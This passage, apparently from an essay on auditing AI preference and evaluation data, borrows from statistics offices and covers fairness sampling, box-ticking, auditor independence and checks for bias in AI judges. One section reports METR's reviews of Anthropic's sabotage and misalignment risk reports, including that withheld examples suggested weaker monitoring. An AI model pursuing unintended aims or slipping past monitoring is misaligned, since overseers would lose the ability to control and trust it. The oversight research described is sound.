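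Measuring fairness takes more labels than measuring average accuracy. If a group makes up a tenth of 1,000 test comparisons, the estimate of its accuracy is based on 100 labels and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The auditor would have to collect extra labels from small groups or accept very rough estimates.

ISO/IEC 5259, a family of international standards from 2024 and 2025, includes measures of data quality and rules for managing it, and it covers labelling. It would suit a contract between a developer and a vendor better than a public audit, since the parties can agree privately which measures to use and what counts as acceptable.

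BetterBench, by Anka Reuel and colleagues, lists 46 good practices for AI tests, from design to retirement. They applied the list to 24 tests in 2024 and found that most didn't report whether differences in scores were statistically significant and didn't make their results easy to reproduce. Article 12 has no equivalent for retirement, although a test that has leaked or that every model passes can mislead people for as long as companies keep reporting scores on it. A test could follow most of these practices and still have wrong answers in its key, so an auditor would also need to recheck a random sample of the answers.

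The best criteria for preference data are probably those of Article 12, plus fairness and reproducibility. For evaluation datasets, an auditor should also apply BetterBench's practices for retiring benchmarks.

### Box-ticking

Critics of audits expect people to work on their scores instead of their data. ASPIRE's early emphasis on plans shows that this is a real danger even when the reviewers are experts. Biemer and colleagues acknowledge that higher ratings indicate better data only to the extent that the criteria reflect real reductions in the risk of error.

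The IMF had a related problem with a separate system in which its own staff rate whether a country's data are good enough for economic analysis. The IMF's *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of its country teams rated the data "adequate" or "broadly adequate", and that evaluators considered the ratings too favourable. Some staff paid too little attention to data quality, and some worried about damaging relations with the country's authorities. The IMF has since increased the number of grades from three to four and introduced a structured questionnaire in which staff have to show how they reached a rating.

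An auditor can make box-ticking harder by requiring evidence for every favourable verdict. Carey and colleagues object to quality reports in which staff say only that they don't think something is a problem. They want links to the analysis. In an audit of preference data, a statement that annotators received training shouldn't count as evidence of accuracy, but a lower rate of contradictions after the training should. The auditor should also pick the rows to inspect, because a developer could prepare a few good examples in advance.

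Even a good audit doesn't guarantee better data. All four Swedish statistics reviewed in 2025 had plans for quality studies that staff hadn't carried out for lack of resources. A developer with a small budget might do more good by having 500 items labeled again than by paying for a long report.

### The auditor's independence

The Code of Practice assumes that statisticians can publish unwelcome results without interference. A data team inside an AI company lacks that protection, and an auditor hired by the company may want another contract. This is a stronger objection to an audit than the risk that it becomes box-ticking, because better evidence doesn't help if the company can stop the auditor from publishing it.

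Statistics offices don't always meet the standard either. The 21 peer-review recommendations on failures of professional independence include calls for clearer rules on how governments appoint and dismiss the heads of statistics offices. Five of the nine countries that Linacre and colleagues compared used quality reviewers who worked for the office but not on the statistic under review. An AI company could likewise start with in-house reviewers who don't report to the team training the model.

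METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tested a more independent arrangement. It reviews reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its own models are low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the passages it planned to withhold from the public. In March, METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted report, and Anthropic then sent a revised version. METR published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on what had changed. METR (2026) did the same in May for a report on the risks of AI systems automating research. Keeping the old version beside the new one is a practice familiar to statistics offices.

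METR's October 2026 review of a later report shows why access matters. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

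Withheld records could change the verdict on a preference dataset in the same way. NVIDIA published HelpSteer2's annotator agreement both before and after filtering. If a company published only the higher, filtered figure, an outsider would need the raw labels to see the difference.

METR reviewed arguments about risk, not preference data, and Anthropic chose to cooperate. A company with worse records might refuse. A contract can deal with some of the other problems. It should let the auditor choose which records to see, publish the verdict without the company's approval, and list any material the company refused to provide. Payment shouldn't depend on the verdict. These terms wouldn't give an auditor the legal protection that a European statistics office has, but readers would at least know what the auditor had seen.

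### Auditing AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge replies and programs to check answers, so an audit of human annotators is out of date for some tasks. If a program can confirm that a calculation is right, auditors don't need to know the age or nationality of the people who used to check such calculations.

An AI judge, however, usually stands in for human opinion, and the developer still needs human labels to find out how well it does so. Suppose a judge prefers the new model in 61 per cent of 10,000 comparisons. The developer also has people label 500 of these pairs, chosen at random. On those 500, the judge prefers the new model 60 per cent of the time and people prefer it 54 per cent of the time. Survey statisticians would correct the larger figure by the difference:

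corrected win rate = 61 + (54 − 60) = 55 per cent

The value of the 10,000 automatic judgments depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual pairs.

| Disagreement on individual pairs | Standard error of the corrected rate | Standard error from the 500 human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |

If the judge disagrees with people on 26 per cent of pairs, about as often as people have disagreed with each other in some studies, the corrected estimate is no more precise than one from the 500 human labels alone. If it disagrees on 10 per cent, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 1,200 human labels. The uncorrected figure of 61 per cent has a tiny sampling error but a bias of about six points.

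The auditor should also show the judge each pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders. If the judge picks the first reply both times, its verdict depends on position, not content. The auditor can also lengthen a reply without adding information to see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the judge favours replies from its own family of models. These tests are cheap because they need no human labels.

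Agreement with people is not always the right goal. On factual questions, a judge may disagree with annotators because the annotators are wrong, and the auditor needs an outside source to decide who is right. When people are divided over a matter of taste, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with most of them but hide the minority's preference, so the auditor should compare the judge's confidence with the actual split between people, separately for different groups.

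Programs that check answers need auditing too, as the faulty hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified show. An auditor can look for such faults by giving the checker known correct answers, written in several ways, and plausible wrong answers.
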